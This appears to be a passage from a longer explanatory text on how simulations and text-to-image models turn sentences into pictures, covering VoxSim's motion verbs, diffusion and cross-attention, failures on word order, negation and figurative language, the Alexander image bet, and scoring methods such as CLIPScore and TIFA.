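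"Roll" and "slide" are a simple case. Both involve moving along a surface without leaving it. When an object slides, the same part of it stays in contact with the surface, and when it rolls, the contact passes to a neighbouring part. For a ball at position x, turned through an angle θ, the code makes these changes for each new frame:

roll: x ← x − r·Δt and θ ← θ + ω·Δt

slide: x ← x − r·Δt

Here Δt is the time since the last frame, r is the ball's radius, which also sets how fast it travels, and ω is how fast it turns. The definition of rolling is loose because it doesn't tie ω to the speed of travel, so a ball could spin far too fast for the distance it covers and still count as rolling. "Hop" needs a different test because the object repeatedly leaves the surface and lands on it again.

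Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy suggest that any two motion verbs, unless they are synonyms, differ in at least one physical feature of the movement, though they say this may be too strong. It probably is, because someone who flees down a street may move exactly like someone who runs down it and differ only in why they are moving.

### What the simulation has to be told

A logician can describe a situation that makes "The ball crossed the room" true without deciding how the ball moved, but a simulation has to show it rolling, sliding or bouncing. In the Brandeis code, if "cross" comes with no manner of motion, the ball's position changes but its angle doesn't, so it slides. If the programmer leaves out the speed or direction, the program either fails to compile or stops with an error.

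The simulation needs a value for every detail of a motion, so it exposes every value the sentence leaves out. A person drawing a clown, by contrast, can hide the clown's feet behind a crate to avoid deciding how he stands. For "put", the only missing value may be the speed, because the sentence gives the destination. "Slide" leaves out speed and direction, and "move" leaves out speed, direction and manner. *Situational Grounding within Multimodal Simulations* (2019) gives the example "touch the block to the book", which does not fully settle where the two objects should end up.

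Knowledge about objects can supply some of the missing values. VoxML (Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy, 2016) is a language for describing objects and events so that a computer can visualise them. Each entry is called a voxeme, and a collection of entries is a voxicon. The entry for a cup records that it is hollow, is symmetrical around its vertical axis and normally stands with its opening upwards. It also records what people can do with the cup, such as grasp it, and under what conditions. For example, they can't put anything in the cup while it is upside down.

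The VoxSim simulator combines these entries with the verb. Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky's *Multimodal Semantic Simulations of Linguistically Underspecified Motion Events* defines "put" as grasping an object, moving it while holding it, and letting go when it reaches the right place. That place depends on the preposition and the object. "On the cup" requires contact, so a knife ends up lying across the rim. "In the cup" requires the knife to be at least partly inside. A knife lying flat won't fit, so VoxSim tries different orientations until one does.

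Some instructions remain ambiguous even with all this knowledge. If the cup is lying on its side, "put the lid on the cup" could mean closing the opening or resting the lid on the part of the cup that now faces up. Both satisfy the rules, so VoxSim picks one at random, and a person has to judge whether the choice was sensible.

### What human judges accepted

Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky ran an experiment on these random choices. They combined 17 verb phrases with 15 objects to make 1,119 sentences, and VoxSim made three videos of each, choosing the missing values at random. For each sentence, eight online workers picked the video or videos that best showed it, or none. In a separate task, eight workers chose from three sentences for each video. The two tasks produced 35,808 judgments, and the researchers first analysed those for "put x near y" and "put x touching y".

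For "near", they sorted the videos into five groups according to how far apart the objects finished.

| Final distance | Chance that a judge accepted the video |
|---|---|
| Closest fifth | 75% |
| Second | 62% |
| Third | 39% |
| Fourth | 37% |
| Farthest fifth | 13% |

In these figures, acceptance falls gradually with distance, with no cutoff between near and not near, and even the closest videos lost a quarter of the votes. But the judges were comparing videos, so a reasonable video could lose because another in its set looked better.

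The results for "touching" are more surprising, because the program's definition required contact and every final position was supposed to satisfy it. Judges accepted 67% of the videos in which one object ended up on top of the other, but only 50% of those in which it ended up on the left. They also disliked movements that took an object from behind the other to the front, or the reverse. Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky suspect that the camera angle was partly responsible. Contact on the far side of an object is hard to see, and it may also be an odd way to make two things touch. A simulation can therefore meet the right conditions for a word and still look wrong to people.

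The experiment also gave a way to choose better values. Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI for Situated Language Understanding*, collected the values from videos that judges had found appropriate and trained a neural network to predict good ones from a sentence. The rules still determined what the verb meant, and the network supplied details such as speed. (Models that learn the whole movement from examples are a different approach.)

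### Finding the wrong rule

Pustejovsky, Krishnaswamy and Do (2017) argue in *Object Embodiment in a Multimodal Simulation* that a simulation lets a person who gives a robot an instruction check how the robot has interpreted it, which they could not otherwise do. Simmons made much the same case for drawings. Explicit rules also let the person trace a wrong picture to its cause. If VoxSim stood the knife upright in the cup for "on the cup", a programmer could open the entry for "on" and check whether it required contact or containment. The WordsEye error table was possible only because the program has separate parts that researchers can examine.

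Inspecting the code of CLOWNS also rules out recall, which Bloom and colleagues worried about in examinations. The program contains no picture of a clown sailing on his head, so when it draws one correctly, it must have combined its rules for clowns, heads and sailing. This is good evidence of a usable inner representation, at least for the few things the rules cover.

The picture is weaker evidence that the program understands sailing. Simmons and Bennett-Novak knew that sailing needs water and wrote that into the function for "sail". People also learn such facts from others, so being given the fact doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding. But somebody who knows why boats need water can answer questions nobody prepared them for, such as what happens to the clown if the boat leaks. CLOWNS can't answer that question because it has no rule about leaks.

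Writing more rules extends the range of sentences a system can handle, but slowly. CLOWNS took about six months of one person's work for its handful of objects. WordsEye had a far larger vocabulary by 2018 but still failed on about two thirds of the ordinary captions. Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky (2020) say that describing by hand what people can do with each object is inefficient and hard to scale.

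They tried to get some of this knowledge from users instead. Diana, an animated figure in their simulated world, responded to a claw-shaped hand gesture by grasping a block, but a plate needs a different grip. The program used the plate's symmetry to work out possible grips, and Diana demonstrated them until the user approved one and showed her a new gesture for it. She could then use the grip in other actions, such as sliding the plate. In another experiment, the program learned from 17 staircases that volunteers had built out of blocks. People rated how closely the program's own staircases resembled real ones, from 0 to 10. The best method averaged 5.8, compared with 2.0 for random moves. The program still relied on spatial relations that researchers had already defined, because there were too few examples to learn from the raw positions of the blocks.

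## How trained image generators follow a sentence, and where they fail

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model fits a huge collection of captioned pictures, and its way of drawing "on" is spread among those numbers. Unlike CLOWNS, it has no rule for "on" that a programmer could look up, so explaining a wrong picture starts with the training method.

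### From noise to a picture

In most of these models, a text encoder turns the written prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. A denoising network then uses those vectors as it turns random noise into a picture in small steps.

Each training example is a picture x₀ with its caption c. The training program mixes the picture with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The step number t runs from 0 to T while a_t falls from about 1 to about 0, so x_t goes from a clean picture to almost pure noise. The network receives x_t, t and c and guesses which noise the program added. Training makes the average squared error of that guess as small as possible:

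L = E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε_θ is the network's guess and E is the average over pictures, noise and steps. Many newer systems use a variant called flow matching, which mixes picture and noise along a straight line between them and trains the network to predict ε − x₀.

This loss measures how well the network predicts the noise, not whether the image matches its caption, so the caption matters only as far as it improves that prediction. Suppose that when a caption mentions both a person and a horse, the person is almost always on the horse. The two nouns then predict the arrangement, and using their order would hardly lower the loss. Relying on the nouns alone is a shortcut, a way of getting the right output without using the information that a test is meant to probe.

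To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise that the network predicts. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise. Most systems also strengthen the influence of the prompt with classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt ∅:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + s · [ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

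The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes. With s = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction, and a larger s exaggerates that difference.

The words reach the picture through cross-attention. Each region i of the forming image has a query vector q_i, and each word w has a key vector k_w and a value vector v_w. The weight that region i gives to word w is

A_w[i] = exp(q_i · k_w / √d) / Σ_u exp(q_i · k_u / √d)

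where d is the length of the vectors and u runs over all the words. The weights for a region add up to 1, and the region receives the weighted sum of the value vectors. Taken over all regions, the weights for one word form a map of where that word has its effect.

These maps give a precise way to describe binding, the attaching of each property and role in a sentence to the right object. For "a blue banana and a green vase", the map for "blue" should cover the same regions as the map for "banana" and stay off the vase. *CCG Diffusion* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that writes such conditions in logic, measures how far the maps violate them, and adjusts the developing image at each step to reduce the violation. Without these adjustments, the image generator Sana drew a yellow banana and a blue vase. Asked for three refrigerators and two rabbits, it drew four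 rabbits, some of them merged with the refrigerators.

### Losing track of the rider

"A horse riding an astronaut" contains the same words as "an astronaut riding a horse", and only their order shows which one is riding. In 2022 Google's Imagen model drew the astronaut on the horse for both prompts.

The text encoder may already have lost the word order. Several models of that period, though not Imagen, used the encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Matching a caption to the right picture among many usually requires knowing only which things the caption mentions. Yamaki and colleagues note that the CLIP encoder represents word order and the relations between words poorly.

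Even if the encoding preserves the word order, attention can still apply it incorrectly. "Horse" and "astronaut" each need a region of the image, and the vectors must also determine which region goes above the other. No part of the system builds a grammatical structure in which "horse" is the subject of "riding".

The third cause is the prior, which is what a trained model produces or assumes by default because it was common in its training data. Guidance makes a generator favour pictures roughly in proportion to p(x) · p(c|x)^s, where p(x) is how common a picture like x is and p(c|x) is how well the prompt fits it, both as the model has learned them. Let H be a picture of a horse riding an astronaut and R the usual arrangement. Then

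p_s(H|c) / p_s(R|c) = [p(H) / p(R)] × [p(c|H) / p(c|R)]^s

In an example with invented numbers, H is 10,000 times rarer than R and s = 7. If the encoding makes the prompt fit H only twice as well as R, the second factor is 2⁷ = 128, and R is still about 78 times as likely as H. If the prompt fits H five times as well, the factor is 5⁷ = 78,125, and H becomes about 8 times as likely as R.

This calculation bears on an argument by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. People had defended Imagen by suggesting that its training set lacked such scenes, or that it had enough common sense to reject them. Marcus (2022), in *Horse rides astronaut*, replied that Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, had got Imagen to draw the scene by wording the prompt more carefully. Imagen could therefore draw it, and Marcus concluded that the failure "can only have one explanation", that it didn't understand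 the original prompt.

Imagen could draw the scene, since the rewording worked, but that doesn't rule out the prior as a cause of the first failure. Clearer wording can make the text outweigh the prior, so a strong prior and a weak reading of the words could both be responsible. Marcus is still right about what matters for a test of understanding, because the first prompt was plain English and a person who understood it would not have needed a better one. He also pointed out that Google had not let him try Imagen, so he was working from published examples.

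Marcus later repeated the test on DALL-E 3, adding a bowl of cherries to avoid reusing a famous prompt word for word. None of the pictures from his single attempt had the horse on top. Google's Gemini produced one correct picture out of three, but only after several rounds of prompting.

### Two studies of DALL-E 2

The first systematic tests used OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, chose 15 relations that psychologists and linguists regard as basic. Eight were physical, such as "in", "on" and "tied to", and seven involved an agent, such as "kicking" and "helping". For each relation they drew five random pairs from a list of six objects and six agents, which gave 75 short prompts like "a box on a knife". They collected 18 images per prompt, 1,350 in all. Each of 169 participants looked at ten grids and selected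 every image that matched the prompt.

On average, participants accepted 22% of the images, with 28% accepted for relations with an agent and 17% for physical relations. The researchers suspect that the 28% is too high, because someone who sees two robots touching and reads "a robot helping a robot" can usually find a way to agree.

"Touching" had the highest acceptance rate of any relation, averaging 42%, but the rate varied widely between prompts. Participants accepted 87% of the images for "child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". The relation was the same, so the difference must come from the things related. DALL-E 2 could likewise draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman inferred that even its correct pictures of spoons in cups were probably due to the many such pictures in its training data. This explanation fits the formula for the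 prior, but they could not inspect the training set to confirm it.

Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022), in *DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes*, tested grammar more broadly, using eight phenomena: the reference of pronouns, passives, word order, coordination, comparatives, negation, ellipsis and structural ambiguity. They found that DALL-E 2 could not reliably work out meanings consistent with the syntax, although young children routinely master all eight. Passives are a useful test because, unlike in contrasting pairs, the nouns swap places without changing who does what. "The horse is ridden by the astronaut" and "the astronaut rides the horse" describe the same scene, so a system that used the grammar correctly would draw the same kind of picture for both.

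### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that the failures came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that solving them would be as hard as building general intelligence. They bet $100. As Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, sets out the terms, they would take the best image model available on June 1, 2025 and give it five prompts, which asked for:

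- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- a man in a factory, painted in oils, who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win if the model got every detail right in at least three scenes, with ten tries at each scene. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. Because some models refused to draw humans, the scenes could use robots instead.

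| Date | Model | Scenes right | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Raters at the data-labelling company Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Raters at Surge |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing |

DALL-E 2 usually drew all the pieces but combined them in the most ordinary way, for instance by putting the lipstick on the astronaut. In September 2022, Alexander claimed in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that three scenes from Imagen had won him the bet. His commenters objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge asked his professional raters to check. They accepted only the cat scene. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe. The robot barely looked like a farmer, its surroundings barely looked like a cathedral,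 and the ball it held was more orange than red. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

*DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* reports the next round, in which five Surge raters judged each picture. DALL-E 3 passed on the cat and the farmer and came close on the astronaut, while Midjourney failed all five scenes. On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o got every scene right on its first try and matched the requested styles much better. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won and accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

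Alexander also gave GPT-4o a harder prompt, for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a red basketball under its arm and reading a newspaper with a given headline, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. GPT-4o couldn't get it quite right. Alexander compared this to a person who hears a long request once and forgets part of it, but he admitted the model has access to the whole prompt throughout.

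In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that image models had "mastered" putting parts together. He argued that any public prompt can end up in training data, and that success on five prompts doesn't show a general ability. He then asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one attempt the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

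Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the five prompts influenced GPT-4o's training. But Marcus's examples also test something different, because most of them give a familiar thing the wrong number of parts. That directly contradicts the model's prior, whereas a farmer with a basketball is merely unusual. The bet shows that by 2025 a model could match properties and roles to the right things in short, odd scenes, but it still tended to fail when many parts had to differ from the usual, as in Marcus's examples.

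### Better encoders, rewriters and unified models

Three changes in design help explain the improvement. Newer systems often use a large language model as the text encoder, and since language models must track who did what to whom, their vectors carry more of the grammar. This helps but isn't enough. Sana, which drew the blue vase, has an encoder of this kind. Yamaki and colleagues also gave it "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope". From the same starting noise, Sana drew the boy holding the telescope every time, so a user who meant that the girl had it would have to reword the sentence.

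A second change is the rewriter, a language model that expands the prompt before the image generator receives it. *Lens* (2026) includes instructions for a rewriter to describe a single scene precisely, add only reasonable details, and turn content that needs simple inference into "explicit visual results" when the answer is unambiguous.

OpenAI went further by building image generation into GPT-4o, a single trained model that both interprets and generates images. ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI launched in April 2026, also reasons in a "thinking" step before drawing, according to PhotoWorkout's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 vs Gemini Nano Banana 2*.

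With these changes, the original test looks easy. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture that Images 2.0 made from a request for a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. All the riders are in the right order. The system also added, unprompted, a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", which doesn't conflict with the request. One selected picture doesn't show how often the system succeeds, but it does show that a horse on an astronaut no longer requires careful wording.

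The extra parts make a picture harder to interpret as evidence. When a rewriter turns "a horse riding an astronaut" into a paragraph about a horse seated on an astronaut's shoulders, the picture shows how the generator followed the paragraph. A mistake in the picture could come from the rewriter or the generator, as in CLOWNS. Some companies do not show users the rewritten prompt.

### "No", "non-" and "without"

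Captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture, so the training loss gives a model little reason to learn what "no" means. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle negation with matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Both prompts require a cup, so a model couldn't pass by drawing nothing. They ran eleven versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 4,800 prompts and generated 211,200 images.

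| Model | One positive statement | One negated statement |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% |

Nine of the eleven models did worse on the negated statement. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest, did better on it, probably only because it often ignored the requested property and so avoided the forbidden one by chance. The researchers note that they did not run a neutral prompt, such as "a cup", which would have shown how often a model avoids the forbidden property by chance.

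Average accuracy fell most for colour, from 85.0% to 31.3%. A model that drew a red cup for both prompts would pass the negated one at most 15% of the time, so "non-" does change the pictures, though not nearly enough. In 41.5% of all failed statements, the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

The same experiment helps explain the failure on Alexander's long fox prompt. FLUX.2-dev satisfied one positive statement 76% of the time and two together 50% of the time, below the 58% (0.763²) expected if the two succeeded independently. With two positive and two negated statements in a prompt, no model passed more than 8.4% of the time. Error rates that are tolerable for one statement compound quickly as statements are added, which is enough to explain why a long prompt goes wrong somewhere without assuming a limited memory.

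Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) tested both open and commercial systems in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. They generated one image for a positive prompt and another for its negated version, then used automatic detectors to estimate how strongly the concept appeared in each. Their index is the difference between the two estimates, so a perfect model scores 1 and a model that ignores negation scores 0. The three open models scored at most 0.038. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 0.090.

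These numbers probably understate how well the models do, because one of the three detectors gave almost every image the same score. But when annotators looked at images from two of the open models, they still saw the negated thing in 87% of the images that should have lacked it. The models mostly drew nearly the same picture for both prompts, and almost never drew the thing only when told to leave it out (3 cases in 600).

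Many image generators have a separate box for things to leave out, which can work better than writing "no" in the prompt. The guidance formula uses the contents of that box in place of the empty prompt, so each step moves the picture away from them. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that this steers the picture without interpreting any negation. Typing "horse" into the box produces fewer horses, but that doesn't show whether the model can understand "no horse".

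### Things a sentence mentions without placing them in the scene

Negation is one of several ways to mention a thing without putting it in the scene. "The coach is as fierce as a tiger" describes a scene without a tiger, and "Maya believes there is a tiger at the ridge" may do so too. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 698 prompts in which a thing is negated, imagined, used as a comparison or hidden from view. They ran the prompts through eight systems and counted the pictures that showed the thing in a way the prompt didn't call for. An imagined tiger in a thought bubble counted as correct. WordsEye also drew thoughts this way.

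Each of the eight systems failed on 41% to 73% of the images. With blunt negations like "no horse anywhere in the scene", the commercial systems made errors in at most 12% of images, compared with 34% to 64% for open models. The commercial results look much better than the index of Gautam and colleagues suggests, but their prompts included less direct negations, such as "an unopened pitcher plant". Every system failed on imagined things in about half the images or more.

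The researchers kept most of the prompts only if Gemini had failed on them at least once, so the failure rates are high by design. As a check, they also tested 397 prompts written by real users and chosen by wording alone. On these, the average failure rates were 60% for negated things, 51% for imagined things and 28% for comparisons.

They then looked inside three open models. They paired each prompt with one that did request the object, so "His vest is as green as a cucumber" was paired with "His vest is green, and he holds a cucumber". In the original prompt, the word "cucumber" still received 83% to 90% as much attention as in its partner. Words such as "no", "like" and "imagines" received less attention than an ordinary word. The link between attention and failure is partly circular, since a region where a cucumber is forming will naturally draw on the word "cucumber". But the low attention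 to "like" suggests that words that cancel or qualify a thing have little influence on the picture.

Rewriting the prompt reduced the failures. The rewriter from Ideogram, an image generation company, often deleted the unwanted word, and it removed 58% of the failures. The rewriter for Qwen-Image usually kept the word and stated that the thing was absent. It removed only 21% of the failures, and for negated things it raised Qwen-Image's own failure rate from 64% to 81%. When the image generator received the word, it tended to draw the thing. If a system with a good rewriter produces a picture that correctly leaves something out, that is evidence that the rewriter understood "no", but not that the image generator did.

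Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, tested newer commercial models on figurative language. They used 193 sentences in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic, such as "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up." A judge model rated each picture from 3 down to 0 on several questions, including whether the subject (the island) was there and whether the picture avoided showing what the subject was compared to (the dragon) as a real object.

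| | DALL-E 2 | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject fully preserved | 69.3% | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| Comparison fully kept out of the scene | 32.3% | 31.6% | 33.2% |
| Comparison mostly or wholly drawn as an object | 60.9% | 57.0% | 61.1% |

On these sentences, GPT-Image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, and Nano Banana Pro, a late-2025 model from Google, were no better than DALL-E 2 at leaving out the dragon. DALL-E 2 also came close to them on the other row, which is odd because it failed all five of Alexander's prompts. The judge's questions may be too coarse to separate good pictures from poor ones. The judge's ratings agreed closely with those of 12 people, but on only 30 images.

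A language model could often supply the missing step. Ma and colleagues had one identify the subject and the comparison, then tell the generator to express the resemblance through colour or shape. This raised GPT-Image-2's score by almost 10 points on their 100-point scale, while a general warning against adding unsupported content raised it by about 1. Image models are changing quickly, and these studies did not cover GPT Image 2.6 or the November 2026 Nano Banana 2.1, both of which Meow Apps (2026) already lists.

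### Image quality, match to the words and knowledge of the world

All the failures so far are mismatches between words and pictures. Marcus, in *Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture and understanding the world*, thinks these are easily confused with two other matters, the quality of the images and whether the system understands the world they show. In 2022 he thought that systems clearly made high-quality images but had mixed success in matching them to the words. He thought that progress towards general intelligence depended on understanding the world.

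Testing the third is difficult because a strange picture may be deliberate. Someone who draws coffee staying in an impossible cup may know perfectly well that it would spill. After a conversation with the philosopher David Chalmers, Marcus tried prompts about parts and their functions, which have clearer right answers:

- "Sketch a bicycle and label the parts that roll on the ground"
- "sketch a person and make the parts that hold things purple"
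- a request for a white bike with "the parts that you push with your feet" in orange

Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, did badly on all of them. Marcus got one very marginal success in ten attempts at the purple hands. He asked whether a system that doesn't understand what wheels are or what they are for could be a major advance.

That conclusion goes further than the pictures allow. Stable Diffusion also had trouble with "draw a white bicycle with green wheels", which names the part and requires no knowledge of its function. A system that can't colour a named part will fail the prompt about feet whether or not it has learned what pedals do, like the students who stumbled over "Doppler effect". (Some models can answer such questions in words but not in pictures.)

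Image generators still had trouble with body parts after 2022. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) asked ChatGPT for a rabbit with four ears. ChatGPT's reply described four ears, but the picture showed two. After he pointed this out, the next picture also showed two. Two years later, in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, the programmer Will Keleher asked Images 2.0 to remove a leg from a spider, and it removed the wrong one.

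Labels improved more than the systems' knowledge of what they were labelling seemed to. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Marcus examined a labelled picture of a bicycle from a more recent system. It looked convincing at first, but the large rear gear was labelled as the rear brake, and a spoke label pointed at empty space. He concedes that the average person couldn't complete the task either. *AI image (mis)labelling*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reported in August 2026 that picture labelling "still goes badly wrong".

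*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) provides better controls for the question Marcus wanted to ask, by setting conditions for a prompt that really requires inference. The prompt must not name the key detail, a literal drawing of the words must not contain it, and the detail must be large enough to see. "A kettle with a scorched base" fails because it names the burn marks, whereas with a prompt about a kettle left on the stove, the generator must infer them. By these conditions, purple hands make a better test than labelled wheels, since labels add the separate difficulty of rendering text.

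*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys* (2026) adds the comparison that Marcus's prompts lacked. Each item has three versions: the first describes a scene under normal laws of nature, the second states an altered law and describes the resulting scene, and the third states only the altered law. If the altered law were that ice is denser than water, only the second version would mention that the ice cubes lie at the bottom of the glass. A model that draws the second version correctly but not the third can draw sunken ice but has failed to work out that the ice should sink. A model that fails both may only have a strong prior for floating ice.

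Even a correct picture on the third version doesn't show which part of the system did the reasoning. *Lens* tells its rewriter to work out simple consequences in advance, so its image generator may receive a prompt that already mentions ice at the bottom. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) separates the rewriter's contribution from the generator's with almost 2,000 tasks written on images of cards, from copying a string to answering a factual question. The instruction outside the image is always "Complete the task shown on the card." In one condition, a rewriter produces a detailed prompt, which often contains the answer. In another, the researchers delete the answer from that prompt before the generator receives it. If the picture is right in the first condition and wrong in the second, the rewriter supplied the answer.

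Huang and colleagues' prompts about hidden things also require inference. In one, a man holds a whiteboard against his chest with "Good luck!" on the hidden side. In another, Tom is behind his desk, reading a letter that says "I miss you". To draw either correctly, a system has to work out what a viewer could see. Gemini turned Tom's letter to face the viewer, so Tom could no longer read it. Commercial systems did no better than open ones on such prompts, and Google's Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) failed on 95% of the images. On the prompts from real users, the average failure rate was 80%.

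Rewriting the prompts hardly helped here. Both rewriters kept the hidden thing in nearly every prompt and described it as visible in about half of them. The error therefore didn't come from the image generator alone, since the language models that prepared its prompts made it too. They may have been able to work out that the words on the whiteboard face the man's chest and still have described them as visible, because their job was to describe a picture vividly.

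## Marking a picture against its sentence

Surge's raters judged DALL-E 3 on the bet's five prompts. They accepted nine of its ten pictures of the cat in a top hat, two of the farmer and none for the other three prompts, according to *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. The cat prompt, "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat", was ambiguous because the man could be wearing the hat, but the raters agreed that the cat was more likely to be wearing it.

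Two pictures nearly matched the prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. To check the verdict on them, Surge showed them without the prompt to people who write detailed image prompts and asked for descriptions. In one picture, the describers saw the fox floating near the astronaut instead of being held. In the other, one person saw a cherry in the fox's mouth and another saw its tongue, but nobody saw lipstick. This check removes the risk that raters who know the prompt will see what they expect, but it is a little harsh, because a describer can leave out something that is there.

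People also disagree about how well an image matches its text. In *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), two annotators rated this match from 1 to 5 for each of 800 generated images. Their agreement was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When annotators instead answered narrow multiple-choice questions about images, agreement was 0.88. The two tasks used different numbers of images, but it makes sense that people disagree less about "how many dogs are there?" than about "does the image match the text?". In *UniGenBench++* (2025), which also used narrow questions, a single annotator matched the consensus of the others 94.8% of the time.

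Raters can disagree even on narrow questions, as Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* when raters judged whether a picture was "highly detailed". Raters may also mark down a picture that matches its prompt because it is ugly. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, and used only the first answer. Human marking is slow and expensive at this scale, so most published scores come from a judge model, a model that marks another model's output.

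### CLIPScore

The simplest automatic mark compares the vectors that CLIP gives to a picture and its caption. If c is the vector for the text and v the vector for the image, then

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where cos measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, chose 2.5 because the cosines they saw ran from about 0 to 0.4, and multiplying spreads them over a range from 0 to 1.

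CLIPScore was designed to mark captions of photographs, and it agreed with human ratings better than earlier methods that compare a caption with several human-written ones. Given a true caption and a copy with one noun swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", CLIPScore gave the true one the higher score 87% of the time. But swapping a noun changes which things the caption mentions, and CLIP is good at detecting that kind of change.

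Winoground tests sensitivity to word order. Each item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and a method passes only if it matches every caption to its picture and every picture to its caption. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports that people pass 85.5% of the items, random guessing 16.7% and CLIPScore 7.8%. CLIPScore would probably give almost the same mark to a picture of a raven holding a key as to one of a woman holding it.

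The same CLIPScore can also mean different things for different kinds of image. Cho and colleagues point out that 0.3 is rather low for a realistic image but high for pixel art.

### Questions generated from the prompt

TIFA replaces the single comparison with a quiz. A language model picks out the elements of the prompt and writes questions with expected answers. A second language model tries to answer them from the prompt alone, and the program drops any question on which the two disagree. A vision-language model, which takes images with text and answers in text, then answers the remaining N questions from the picture:

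TIFA = (number of answers that match the expected ones) / N

On the 800 rated images, TIFA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores and the ratings put the images in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

Cho and colleagues found two faults in such quizzes. Some questions overlap, so "is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" count the motorcycle twice. The answering model can also contradict itself, for example by answering that there is no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue. Their method, named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, asks one yes/no question about each fact and skips any question that depends on an earlier one answered "no".

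A prompt from the bet describes a woman in a library who has "a raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth". A picture could get everything right except that the woman is holding the key.

| Question | Asked only if there is | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a woman? | | Yes |
| Is there a library? | | Yes |
| Is the woman in the library? | a woman and a library | Yes |
| Is there a raven? | | Yes |
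| Is the raven on the woman's shoulder? | a woman and a raven | Yes |
| Is there a key? | | Yes |
| Is the key in the raven's mouth? | a raven and a key | No |

The share of correct answers is 6/7, or 86%. An all-or-nothing mark is 0, as the condition for a faithful picture requires, because the sentence is false of the scene. A system that used only the four nouns would draw a woman, a library, a raven and a key, would naturally put the woman inside the library, and would score 71% without any attention to who has what.

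The share also depends on how the tester splits the sentence. A tester who thinks "Is there a library?" is redundant would ask six questions, and the same picture would score 83%. The all-or-nothing mark stays at 0 either way, but it can't show which part went wrong.

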